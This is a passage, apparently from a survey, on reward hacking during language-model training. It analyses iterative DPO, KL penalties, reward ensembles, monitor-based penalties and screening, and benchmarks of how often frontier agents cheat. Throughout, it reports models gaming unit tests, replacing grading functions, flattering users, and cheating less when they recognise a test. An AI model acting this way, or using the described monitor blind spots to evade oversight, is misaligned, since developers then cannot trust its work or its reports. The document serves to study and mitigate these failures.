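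An answer that appears in few comparisons can also win by luck. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study a case with three possible answers, including a good one that is compared often and a poor one that is compared only once. If the true gap between these two is 1 unit of reward, the poor answer wins its one comparison 27% of the time, and training has no other evidence about it. They prove that, for a dataset of any size, there are such cases in which DPO and several of its variants have at least a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 of reward on a scale from 0 to 1. A single unlucky loss by a good answer can likewise make a policy worse than its starting point. The proof covers policies that stay close to their starting point, so a small KL divergence does not rule out these failures.

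Here the fixed dataset is a disadvantage, because if the policy sampled the poor answer again, a reasonably accurate evaluator would soon rank it below better ones. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that preference optimization on fixed data mostly reweights behaviour the model can already produce, and that a curated set of answers may miss failures that appear only in the model's own output.

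### Offline reinforcement learning

The same weakness is more severe in *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns from a log of past decisions without trying any new ones. The log might hold a robot's earlier runs, each entry recording a state *s*, an action *a*, a reward *r* and the next state *s*′. Many such methods train a network *Q*(*s*, *a*) to estimate the total reward that follows from an action, by moving it towards

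$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for slightly less. The maximum runs over every action available in *s*′, including those that nobody took. For those, the network's value is a guess.

Suppose the log shows that one action is worth 1.0, and nine other actions, all worth 0, never appear in it. The network's guesses for those nine are off by random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one guess exceeds 1.0 is 79% (1 − 0.841⁹), and the policy then picks an action that earns nothing. This is the winner's curse from best-of-n selection, with untried actions in place of sampled answers. The error also spreads to earlier states, because each state's target contains the next state's inflated maximum. If every maximum is too high by 0.5 and γ is 0.99, the error can build up to about 50.

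An agent that could act would try the overrated action, earn nothing and lower its estimate. The offline agent never gets that correction because its dataset is fixed. Its evaluator is the learned *Q*, and every training step uses *Q* to score actions outside the data, which breaks the second condition for the protection.

The standard remedy is pessimism. Rashidinejad and Tian mention two forms, lowering the estimated value of poorly covered actions and keeping the policy close to the one that produced the dataset. Barla and colleagues apply the idea to DPO by training several policies on separate parts of the comparisons and combining them. The combined policy gives each answer roughly the lowest probability that any of them gives it, so it rarely produces an answer that only one of them makes likely. For problems small enough to list every answer, Barla and colleagues prove that the combined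 policy can compete with any policy the data cover well. Standard DPO lacks this guarantee unless the data cover every candidate policy.

### Training on a model's own best answers

A method closely related to repeated best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring share of a model's answers to many questions and fine-tunes the model on them with the ordinary supervised loss. The dataset is fixed within each round. But the model generated the answers and the evaluator selected among them, so repeating the procedure lets the model influence which answers the evaluator scores.

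Suppose the program keeps the top tenth of the answers, and an exploit that makes up 0.1% of them always scores highest. Out of 10,000 answers, ten are exploits, and all ten are among the 1,000 kept, so the exploit makes up 1% of the training set. If the model learns to reproduce that set faithfully, the next 10,000 answers contain 100 exploits. All 100 are kept and make up 10% of the next training set. In the third round, 1,000 answers are exploits, and they make up the entire training set.

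| Round | Exploit always in the top tenth | Exploit in the top tenth 30% of the time | First filtered set, reused every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.9% | 1% |
| 3 | 100% | 2.7% | 1% |
| 5 | 100% | 24% | 1% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 1% |

Keeping the top tenth multiplies an exploit's share by at most ten per round, much as best-of-n multiplies it by at most *n*. The last column shows a truly fixed dataset, in which filtering raises the exploit's share only once.

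With a test suite that only passes or fails answers, the exploit levels off if the model can solve some of the questions and takes over if it can't solve any, as in the earlier table of training rounds.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) ran the closest experiment, in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They compared ordinary DPO on fixed pairs with a three-round version. In each round, the policy wrote several answers per question, a preference model trained on the original pairs picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained on those. A separate reward model supplied the true preferences, so they could flip a chosen share of the labels at random. The table gives a 2.8-billion-parameter policy's average win rates against the starting model's answers and the dataset's preferred answers.

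| Method | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the fixed pairs | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Own answers, round 1 | 41.2% | 40.9% | 19.3% |
| Own answers, round 2 | 61.8% | 44.2% | 12.8% |
| Own answers, round 3 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With clean labels, and even with 30% of them flipped, three rounds of training on the policy's own answers worked better than training on the fixed pairs. With 45% flipped, an answer that should win 90% of its comparisons wins only 54%, so the preference model had little to learn from except chance patterns in the data. DPO on the fixed pairs still produced a policy slightly better than the starting model by the true reward. The policy trained on its own answers got worse in every round, and by the end it beat the starting model only 17% of the time. The same label noise did much more damage when the policy chose what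 the preference model would judge. The noise was random and very heavy, so the result doesn't show how often a realistic evaluator would cause such a collapse.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports no consistent sign of reward hacking over repeated rounds of DPO on improved answers, and worse results when the data stayed fixed between rounds. But the check was whether scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and truthfulness held steady, and a policy could exploit a judge of chat answers without losing points on those tests.

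### What a reward model adds

It is odd that training a policy on its own answers helps at all. The preference model learned what people want only from the original comparisons, and the policy's new answers add no human opinions. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) formalize this argument as a theorem in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. If the reward model and the policy can express the same set of scoring rules, and training finds the best of them, then training through a reward model produces the same policy as training on the comparisons directly.

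In practice, a fixed dataset doesn't keep a model away from evaluator flaws. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* used DPO to train a policy on a fixed set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. It then drew 25 summaries per post from the policy and used a reward model trained on the same comparisons to pick the best and worst for another round of DPO. A later version of the paper reports win rates against human summaries, judged by GPT-4o. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters won 49.7% of the time after DPO on the fixed data and 52.2% after a second pass over that data. A round of DPO on its own summaries brought the win rate to 59.3%.

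Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from relatively few comparisons, and reinforcement learning then returns only policies that are optimal for some simple rule. Training directly on the comparisons has to search among all policies, including many that fit the data by accident. They support this with two tasks where judging should be no simpler than writing. Training on the policy's own output added about one point for two-word summaries, and nothing when the score counted word overlap with a hidden reference summary. These results don't prove the explanation, because the two tasks also differ from ordinary summarising in other ways.

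Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that when they flipped preference labels at random, the policy memorised the flipped labels completely, while a separate preference model of the same size stayed at chance. They also used the preference model without generating new answers, by having it supply a probability for each original pair, which DPO then learns alongside the recorded label. This raised the average win rate from 63.3% to 68.0% on clean labels, about half the gain from three rounds of training on the policy's own answers. With 45% of the labels flipped, the method reached 39.9% without collapsing.

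If Swamy and colleagues are right, the narrowing filters out many random mistakes, because the reward model can't memorise them. But a preference for longer answers is systematic and very simple, so the reward model should learn it readily, and the policies that are optimal for that reward model will write very long answers. This is an inference from their hypothesis, which they tested only for its effect on quality.

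The argument about information applies only to a reward model trained on the same fixed data. A test suite that runs a new program, or a person who reads a new answer, gives a verdict that was not in the data before. The policy can learn something true from that verdict, but it can just as easily learn where the evaluator is weak.

### An exploit learned from correct answers

Even a dataset with no errors in its labels can make a model more inclined to exploit evaluator flaws. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that listed their tests, including one wrong test that a model could pass only by writing a special case for it. When an added instruction told the model to pass the tests even if that took special-casing, it did so in 28% of its answers. The researchers drew ten answers per problem and kept only honest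 solutions. They checked many of these by hand and removed two or three exploits that the automatic judge had missed, which left 146 examples.

They then removed the instruction that had encouraged cheating from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these honest solutions. On new problems of the same type, the model exploited the faulty tests more often than before the fine-tuning. When they left the instruction in the training prompts, the exploit rate fell.

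The labels covered only the final code, but the supervised loss also trained the model to reproduce the reasoning before it. Half of the reasoning mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. Because the instruction that would have explained this reasoning was absent, the model learned to reason this way unprompted. In reinforcement learning terms, the propensity to exploit rose even though the false-positive rate was zero.

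The effect depends on the model. Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 examples. Exploitation rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already exploited the tests often before training. In every model, training without the instruction led to more exploitation than training with it. The researchers say the effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack their rewards today, and they confirmed it only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of the task.

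Replies to the post disputed how surprising the result is. One pointed out that the filter removed every exploit from the training answers but not from the test, so the two differ. Several others asked for an experiment that trains on the code alone, without the reasoning. If the increase disappeared in that experiment, developers could deal with it by filtering the reasoning as strictly as the answers.

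## What limits how much an optimizer can exploit?

Filtering the training data did not stop GPT-4o-mini from learning to exploit faulty tests. Most developers also optimise against a flawed evaluator, and they try to limit the damage by keeping the policy close to a model they already trust or by lowering the scores of suspicious answers.

### A charge for leaving the reference model

The usual way to hold a policy in place is the KL penalty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, write it as a charge on each answer's score:

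$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π_ref is the starting policy, or reference model, and τ sets the size of the penalty. If the policy now gives an answer 100 times as often as the reference model does, the penalty is 4.6τ. The best policy under this reward gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(*y* | *x*) *e*^(*r*/τ), which is the starting point for deriving DPO.

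Suppose the reference model produces an exploit with probability *p*, and the exploit scores *D* more than every other answer. Its share of the best policy's outputs is

$$\frac{p\,e^{D/\tau}}{1 - p + p\,e^{D/\tau}}$$

With *D* = 1:

| Exploit's probability in the reference model | Share at τ = 0.2 | Share at τ = 0.1 | Share at τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 13% | 96% | over 99.9% |
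| One in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| One in a billion | under 0.001% | 0.002% | 33% |

The exploit makes up half of all outputs when τ equals *D*/ln(1/*p*), which is 0.072 for the one-in-a-million case. Around that value, a small change in τ can take the exploit from rare to nearly all of the policy's outputs. A developer who has never seen the exploit knows neither *p* nor *D*.

Among answers with equal scores, the penalty keeps the reference model's proportions, so if the reference model solves a problem honestly 1,000 times as often as it cheats, the best policy does too. The penalty does badly when the honest improvement is modest. Suppose a better way of answering scores only 0.2 more than ordinary answers and starts at one in a thousand outputs. If nothing else competes with it, it makes up half of the outputs at τ = 0.029. An exploit that starts at one in a million with an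 advantage of 1 would already have taken over at a much larger τ, so no single weight allows the improvement without also allowing the exploit.

Coste and colleagues found that a KL penalty alone needed a weight of 0.2 to stop overoptimization, which lowered performance considerably. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

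### When the evaluator's errors have heavy tails

The table assumes that no exploit scores more than 1 above the other answers. A learned reward model may have no such ceiling, and then how well the penalty works depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Let *q*(*t*) be the probability that an answer from the reference model scores above *t* purely because of evaluator error. Suppose the policy moves a small share ε of its answers into that group and changes nothing else. The average proxy score rises by roughly ε*t* or more, and the KL divergence is

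$$\varepsilon \ln\frac{\varepsilon}{q(t)} + (1-\varepsilon)\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-q(t)} \;\le\; \varepsilon \ln \frac{1}{q(t)}$$

whenever ε is at least *q*(*t*). If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, ln(1/*q*) grows roughly as *t*²/2, so the charge rises faster than the gain. If the errors have a heavy tail, for instance *q*(*t*) = 1/*t*³, then ln(1/*q*) is only 3 ln *t*. The table shows the cost of moving 1% of answers.

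| Scores the policy moves to | Rise in average proxy score, at least | KL cost in nats, normal errors | KL cost in nats, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.014 |
| Above 100 | 1 | 50 | 0.08 |
| Above 1,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.15 |

With heavy tails, the policy can raise its average proxy score by 10 with about a quarter of the KL divergence of best-of-4. Moving fewer answers to higher scores gives a larger gain for a smaller KL penalty. If ε = 1/√*t*, the gain is √*t* and the penalty is at most 3τ ln *t*/√*t*, so for any τ, the gain grows without limit and the penalty shrinks to zero as *t* grows. Almost all of the policy's answers look the same as before, and if the overrated ones are no better than average, the true score doesn't rise.

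A real model has a finite number of possible answers of a given length, so its scores have a maximum. In practice, that maximum matters less than whether scores are still climbing steeply among the rarest answers, and 10,000 samples provide very little evidence about an answer that occurs once in a billion. Scores from test suites that only pass or fail can't have heavy tails. A developer can also cap a reward model's scores, which bounds *D*, so the first table applies again, with the same problems.

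### Several reward models at once

Some of a reward model's mistakes come from chance details of its training, such as the order of the examples. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose four of the five models give a bad answer 0.2 and the fifth gives it 5, while all five give a good answer 1. The bad answer wins on the average score, 1.16 to 1. It loses on the lowest score, 0.2 to 1, and it also loses if half the variance is subtracted from the average, −0.68 to 1.

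Their experiments followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter model in place of human raters. In some runs they also flipped 25% of the preference labels, because human raters disagree at about that rate. With best-of-n selection up to *n* = 12,500, neither the lowest-score rule nor the variance rule led to overoptimization, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the lowest-score and variance rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed it with no notable loss of performance. Used alone, the penalty needed 20 times that weight.

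Ensembles probably handle random label noise better than other kinds of error. If the labellers liked long answers, however, all five models overrate length, so even the lowest of the five scores is too high, and the variance is close to zero. Adding more models trained on the same labels wouldn't help.

### Marking down unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, turn the curiosity bonus into a penalty. They sample ordinary answers from a language model and train a small network *P* to reproduce the reward model's internal activations *T* on them. The network does well on answers like those it trained on and badly on strange ones, so its error serves as a measure of strangeness, which they subtract from the score:

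$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y) \rVert^2$$

Best-of-n then picks the answer with the highest cautious score. The method needs prompts but no new human labels. In a simplified linear setting, Yu and colleagues prove that its advantage over ordinary best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √(log *n*).

They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three benchmarks, scoring up to 512 answers per question. They had trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

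| Benchmark | How the program chose | Best accuracy at any *n* | Accuracy at *n* = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| | Familiarity only | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| | Both | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | Reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| | Familiarity only | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| | Both | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | Reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
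| | Familiarity only | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| | Both | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, combining the two signals works as intended. On the other two benchmarks, the best rule is to pick the most familiar-looking answer without using the reward model, and adding the reward model back makes results worse. The reward model evidently scored answers poorly on those tasks, so the results are stronger evidence for staying close to ordinary answers than for this way of combining the two signals.

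Using familiarity as a safeguard misses exploits written in ordinary prose and may penalize brilliant solutions that look unfamiliar. If the policy were trained on the cautious score, rather than only supplying candidates to be scored, the small network would become another evaluator whose errors the policy could exploit.

### Asking people again

Every method so far has relied on what the reward model learned before optimisation began. New human labels on the policy's current answers add information, just as the expert's advice did for Ross and colleagues' driver. These labels help if the exploit is common enough to appear in the labelled sample and the raters can see what is wrong with it.

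The first condition depends heavily on timing. Take the exploit from the earlier growth calculation, which starts at 0.1% of outputs and makes up half of them after 506 units of training. If people label 1,000 answers every 250 units, they see about one exploit at the start, two at 250 units and 100 at 500 units, when the rapid growth is nearly over. If they label 1,000 every 100 units, the batch at 400 contains about five. Five corrections in 1,000 may or may not be enough to change how a reward model scores the exploit, but a person reading the batch would at least have a chance to notice it. For an exploit that grows this way, splitting the same labelling budget into more rounds probably helps more than enlarging each round.

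Collecting new labels more often doesn't help if raters can't recognize the exploit. The raters who mistakenly thought a simulated hand was grasping an object would label the same trick a success again, and each new round of labels would strengthen the error.

### Attacking the reward model first

A developer can train another model to look for exploits rather than wait for the policy to find them. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) call this model the Hacker and train it against a frozen reward model. They also train a classifier, the Auditor, alongside it to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker gets a higher reward for answers that the Auditor classifies as genuine, so both keep adapting.

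The program labels exploits automatically. For each question, it takes the difference in activations between the preferred answer and the rejected one as the direction of real improvement. A Hacker answer counts as an exploit if it outscores the preferred answer but lies in some other direction. After this contest, the real policy trains on *r* × *A*^γ, where *A* is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine and γ sets how sharply the reward falls as that probability drops.

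The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means manipulating visible unit tests or hardcoding their answers.

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness | Gaming rate | Passed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
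| PPO with averaged ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor adjusts the reward | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor clearly did best, though its policy still gamed the tests almost five times as often as the starting model. Another method searched for exploits on which two reward models disagreed, and it left sycophancy 11.2 points higher than the Auditor did. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to bias that both reward models learned from the same data, a weakness that ensembles share.

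The Auditor may share some of that weakness. If raters prefer flattery, the Auditor learns to accept it as genuine. Beigi and colleagues reduce the risk by checking the preferred answers against a ground-truth measure for each task, which a developer won't always have. The multiplication is also safe only for positive scores, because shrinking an exploit's negative score towards zero raises it. Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor while the real policy trains, arguing that the Hacker has already pushed it harder than ordinary training would. That argument holds only if the Hacker found the kinds of exploit that the real policy will find.

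### A monitor inside the reward

The Auditor is a monitor whose verdict changes the reward, and any such monitor is itself an evaluator with errors. *Steering RL Training*, an open benchmark, compares two ways of using a monitor. A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of a flagged answer. Screening drops the flagged answer from the update, so the policy doesn't learn from it.

The benchmark trains Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a flaw in the test set-up that lets an answer replace the function that grades it. Before training, the model used or attempted this exploit in 0.09% of answers. When it was trained without a monitor, the exploit took over within about 80 to 100 steps in every run, and the trained model used it in 79% of its test answers. At 256 answers per step, 0.09% is an exposure of about 0.23. The line fitted by Lyu and colleagues would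 predict a wait of more than 1,000 steps at that exposure, so takeoff times evidently don't carry over between set-ups.

How large must a penalty be? Let a correct answer, or an exploit that fools the tests, earn *R*, and let each flag cost *P*. The monitor catches a share *h* of exploits and wrongly flags a share *f* of honest answers. If the policy solves a share *s* of the problems honestly, an exploit earns *R* − *hP* on average and an honest attempt earns *sR* − *fP*. As long as the monitor catches exploits more often than it flags honest answers, honest work pays better when

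$$\frac{P}{R} > \frac{1-s}{h-f}$$

| Monitor | Policy solves 35% | Policy solves 10% | Policy solves 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 0.81 | 1.13 | 1.24 |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 5% | 1.44 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 30% | 1.63 | 2.25 | 2.48 |

Each entry is the smallest penalty that works, as a multiple of the reward for a correct answer. Harder problems need larger penalties, which also punish honest work more heavily when it is flagged by mistake.

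*Steering RL Training* set *P* equal to *R*, ran 200 steps and repeated each condition with three random seeds. With a ground-truth monitor, the exploitation rate ended near 0% under the penalty and at 0.9% under screening, and both models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Some exploitation survived screening because answers that solved the problem and also replaced the grading function still earned reward, which continued to reinforce the replacement.

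The researchers then flipped some of the true labels at random to simulate worse monitors. Because the model solved about 20% of its training problems at the start, the formula gives a minimum penalty of exactly 1 for a monitor that is right 90% of the time. The penalty in those runs was equal to that minimum, and the exploit spread in one of the three. The formula also predicts that the penalty will fail at 70% accuracy, but no penalty run at that level ended with more than 20% exploitation. The runs may have been too short. A monitor with 70% accuracy halves the exploit's advantage, which should roughly double the time the exploit takes to spread, to about 160 to 200 steps.

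A language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was right only about half the time during training but caught 85% to 95% of exploits. Using its verdicts as a penalty still gave protection, but when they were used for screening, two of the three runs ended in exploitation. When a monitor drops most of a batch, the exploits it missed make up a large part of what remains and can spread in a few steps. At equal monitor accuracy, screening reduced coding ability by 2.3 percentage points less than the penalty did. Three seeds are too few to rank the methods with much confidence.

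*hacktrace* (2026), which builds a penalty from a detector of shortcuts in generated code, finds a similar threshold. When the penalty is no larger than the reward, a detected shortcut can still score higher than an honest failure. After 120 steps at a penalty weight of 1, the model still cheated in 30% to 39% of its answers. With longer training at that weight, cheating fell to zero under the *hacktrace* detector but was 50.9% under a detector that relied on the model's self-reports.

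### Monitors with patterns in their errors

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) extended the benchmark to ten seeds, 400 steps and two more tasks, with less encouraging results. Most runs with an ordinary judge or probe (a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations) still ended in exploitation. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well or better, even when they were only 70% accurate and the real monitors had scored higher before training.

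The real monitors made systematic mistakes, and training moved the policy towards answers they missed. On three of the seeds, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, while the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by between 30% and 34%. A judge held back for checking would therefore have caught less than its accuracy before training suggested.

The probe in *Steering RL Training* prevented exploitation in all three penalty runs, probably because it was trained on examples from the same kind of loophole. Wong and colleagues' standard probes were trained on other data. When they built a probe from exploits in earlier runs of the same task, it also suppressed exploitation. The suppression was complete in repeats of those runs, but with new seeds the policy's activations drifted, which lowered the probe's scores. A developer who already has examples of an exploit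 can therefore build a fairly good monitor for it, but this helps little with exploits nobody has seen.

Light penalties did not stop the exploit from spreading, while heavy ones made the monitor a large part of the reward. With the heaviest of the penalties proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Easier problems reduced exploitation even without a monitor, as the formula suggests. When the model could solve 49% of the problems at the start, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in exploitation, compared with all of them when it could solve 20%. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed exploitation without some loss of performance. In a medical question-answering task, however, their best judge set-up reduced it to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with no loss they could measure.

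A monitor's blind spots are worse than general weakness, because screening multiplies an exploit's exposure by the share of its copies that the monitor misses. Suppose one exploit makes up 1% of outputs and the monitor misses 2% of them, while a rarer one makes up 0.1% and the monitor misses 60%. After screening, the rarer exploit has three times the exposure of the common one, so it should spread first, as happened in Lyu and colleagues' runs when they blocked a judge's most exploited flaw.

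For an exploit that the monitor never flags, *h* is zero, and no penalty reduces its reward. Raising the penalty makes the exploit relatively more attractive, because false alarms lower the reward for honest work. The general objection to penalising only detected violations is that training then favours undetected ones. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tested monitors with this kind of blind spot and found that policies penalised for detected exploits still had a high rate of undetected ones.

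### How often current models cheat

Outsiders can't see which of these limits the large developers use, but they can measure how often the finished models cheat. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (TechRadar, 6 December 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than others. Its source is most likely the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan had launched five days earlier. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds figures for several more of the models.

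| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models differ greatly in how often they cheat, and OpenAI and Anthropic models take the first seven places for cheating least. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. A model that cheated once in five runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, so the order of the top few models may not mean much.

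A low cheating rate can also depend on whether the model recognises that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one artificial environment, but in only 7% when the prompt stated that the environment belonged to a benchmark. The same statement lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. On the group's own unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two tie on Gray Swan's benchmark. peralice describes the findings as very tentative.

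Other tests from 2026 give higher figures, mostly for older models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five models in a British government test had cheated on cybersecurity tasks. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to UK AISI, which ran the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that increasingly stern instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under the instructions.

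Seeing another agent's exploit also makes an agent more likely to cheat, without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat that had passed, 94% cheated, including agents that rarely did so alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The memory of a solution file had a similar effect in Roth and colleagues' games.

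An agent that cheats in 0.8% of its runs on a task has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in the 100 runs of a best-of-100 selection.

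## Is a training process that finds exploits an adversary?

In Wong and colleagues' experiments, policies trained against a monitor drifted towards the answers that the monitor missed. An adversary who knew the monitor's weaknesses would do much the same, and some researchers describe training as an adversary. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that learns from human ratings to agree with ambiguous requests instead of questioning them, and says that "the training signal itself acts as the adversary". *Reward Under Attack* (2026), a study of process reward models, asks whether ordinary reinforcement learning exploits their weaknesses "without adversarial intent".

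Whether developers call the training process an adversary affects what they do. Those who expect an adversary have to assume that it will find every flaw, however obscure, and need an evaluator that holds up in the worst case, while those who expect accidents can concentrate on the flaws with the highest exposure.

Human attackers have three properties that a training process might share. They exploit whatever the evaluator gets wrong (selection). When somebody fixes one weakness, they move to another (adaptation). They know there is an evaluator, form an idea of how it works and plan around it (planning). People who disagree about the label "adversary" often have different properties in mind. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* uses "adversarial" both for the agreeable chatbot, which requires only selection, and for an agent that reads a checker's source code to extract the expected outputs,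 which is much closer to planning.

### Selecting for errors

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant explains in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) how a search can reach extreme results without being hostile. A number drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 has a less than 0.01% chance of exceeding 4, but the largest of a million such draws has an almost 100% chance.

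His other example is about small mistakes in the target. If you draw ten numbers at random between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499, it is almost as likely to lie near 0 as near 1. With 10,000 draws, it is practically certain to lie near 1, whereas the number furthest from 0.501 would lie near 0. An error of 0.002 in the target therefore hardly affects a weak search but determines the outcome of a strong one. Garrabrant stresses that this is true of any optimization, adversarial or not.

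A reader of his post objected that optimization cannot find an exploit that doesn't exist. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the most robust judge accepted each of the 14 worthless answers on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

The policy gradient shows how training selects for errors. Write the proxy score as the true score *v* plus the evaluator's error *e*. The gradient then splits into two averages:

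$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, v\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, e\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

An evaluator's score can be split into the answer's true quality and the evaluator's error, so a policy-gradient update is the sum of two averages, one for each part. The quality term pushes the policy towards better answers, and the error term pushes it towards overrated ones, with equal weight. Random errors cancel out in the error term, but systematic errors keep pushing the policy in the same direction.

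So training does select for errors, though not in the way an attacker would. Suppose a policy can give three answers to a question:

| Answer | True score | Evaluator's error | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Padded | 0.8 | +0.3 | 1.1 |
| Bare phrase | 0 | +0.9 | 0.9 |

An attacker whose goal was to fool the evaluator would choose the bare phrase, which has the largest error. Training favours the padded answer, which has the highest total, or the careful answer if the policy never pads. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that fewer unmonitored runs ended in exploitation when the model could already solve more of the problems, whereas such an attacker would keep exploiting the evaluator even if honest work became easier.

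Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued in 2022 that the danger lies in agents built to care about a grader's verdict. In their parable, a mother wants her son to work hard. One version of the boy cares about working hard, and another cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard. They behave alike at first, but as the second boy gets cleverer, he notices flaws in her judgement and starts looking for whatever she would rate highest, even if it has nothing to do with school. Such an agent actively searches for inputs that fool its grader, and the more plans it compares, the more the grader tends to overrate the one it picks (the winner's curse). Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an agent of similar intelligence.

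Turner and Baker exempt the use of a grader in training. Rewarding an agent each time it touches a diamond changes the agent, but the agent need not care about the reward or whoever gives it. The exemption is sound for planning but weaker for selection, because the winner's curse depends on the number of options and the size of the errors, and requires no motive. A training run that scores 76,800 outputs has many options. Training is still a milder selector than the boy in the parable, because each update reinforces every output that scored above average, not only the top one, and a flaw that no sample triggers does not affect the updates.

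Turner has also argued that reinforcement learning need not produce agents that pursue reward, largely because training can't reinforce reward tampering that a policy never tries. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human preferences, replied that agents can learn to pursue reward without making a rare discovery. Unless developers take extraordinary care to make the reward perfect, he argued, completing the task and earning the reward won't always coincide, even for the behaviour they intended.

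Whether Christiano is right depends on the kind of error. If an evaluator slightly overrates long answers, nearly every batch contains both longer and shorter answers, so nearly every update pushes the policy towards longer ones. An exploit that appears once in 100,000 answers turns up in only about 0.3% of batches of 256. In Lyu and colleagues' runs without planted exploits, the exploits were worthless strings of this rarer kind, and the policy exploited none of them. Christiano's reply therefore works for biases that affect ordinary answers, but Turner's point still holds for isolated flaws.

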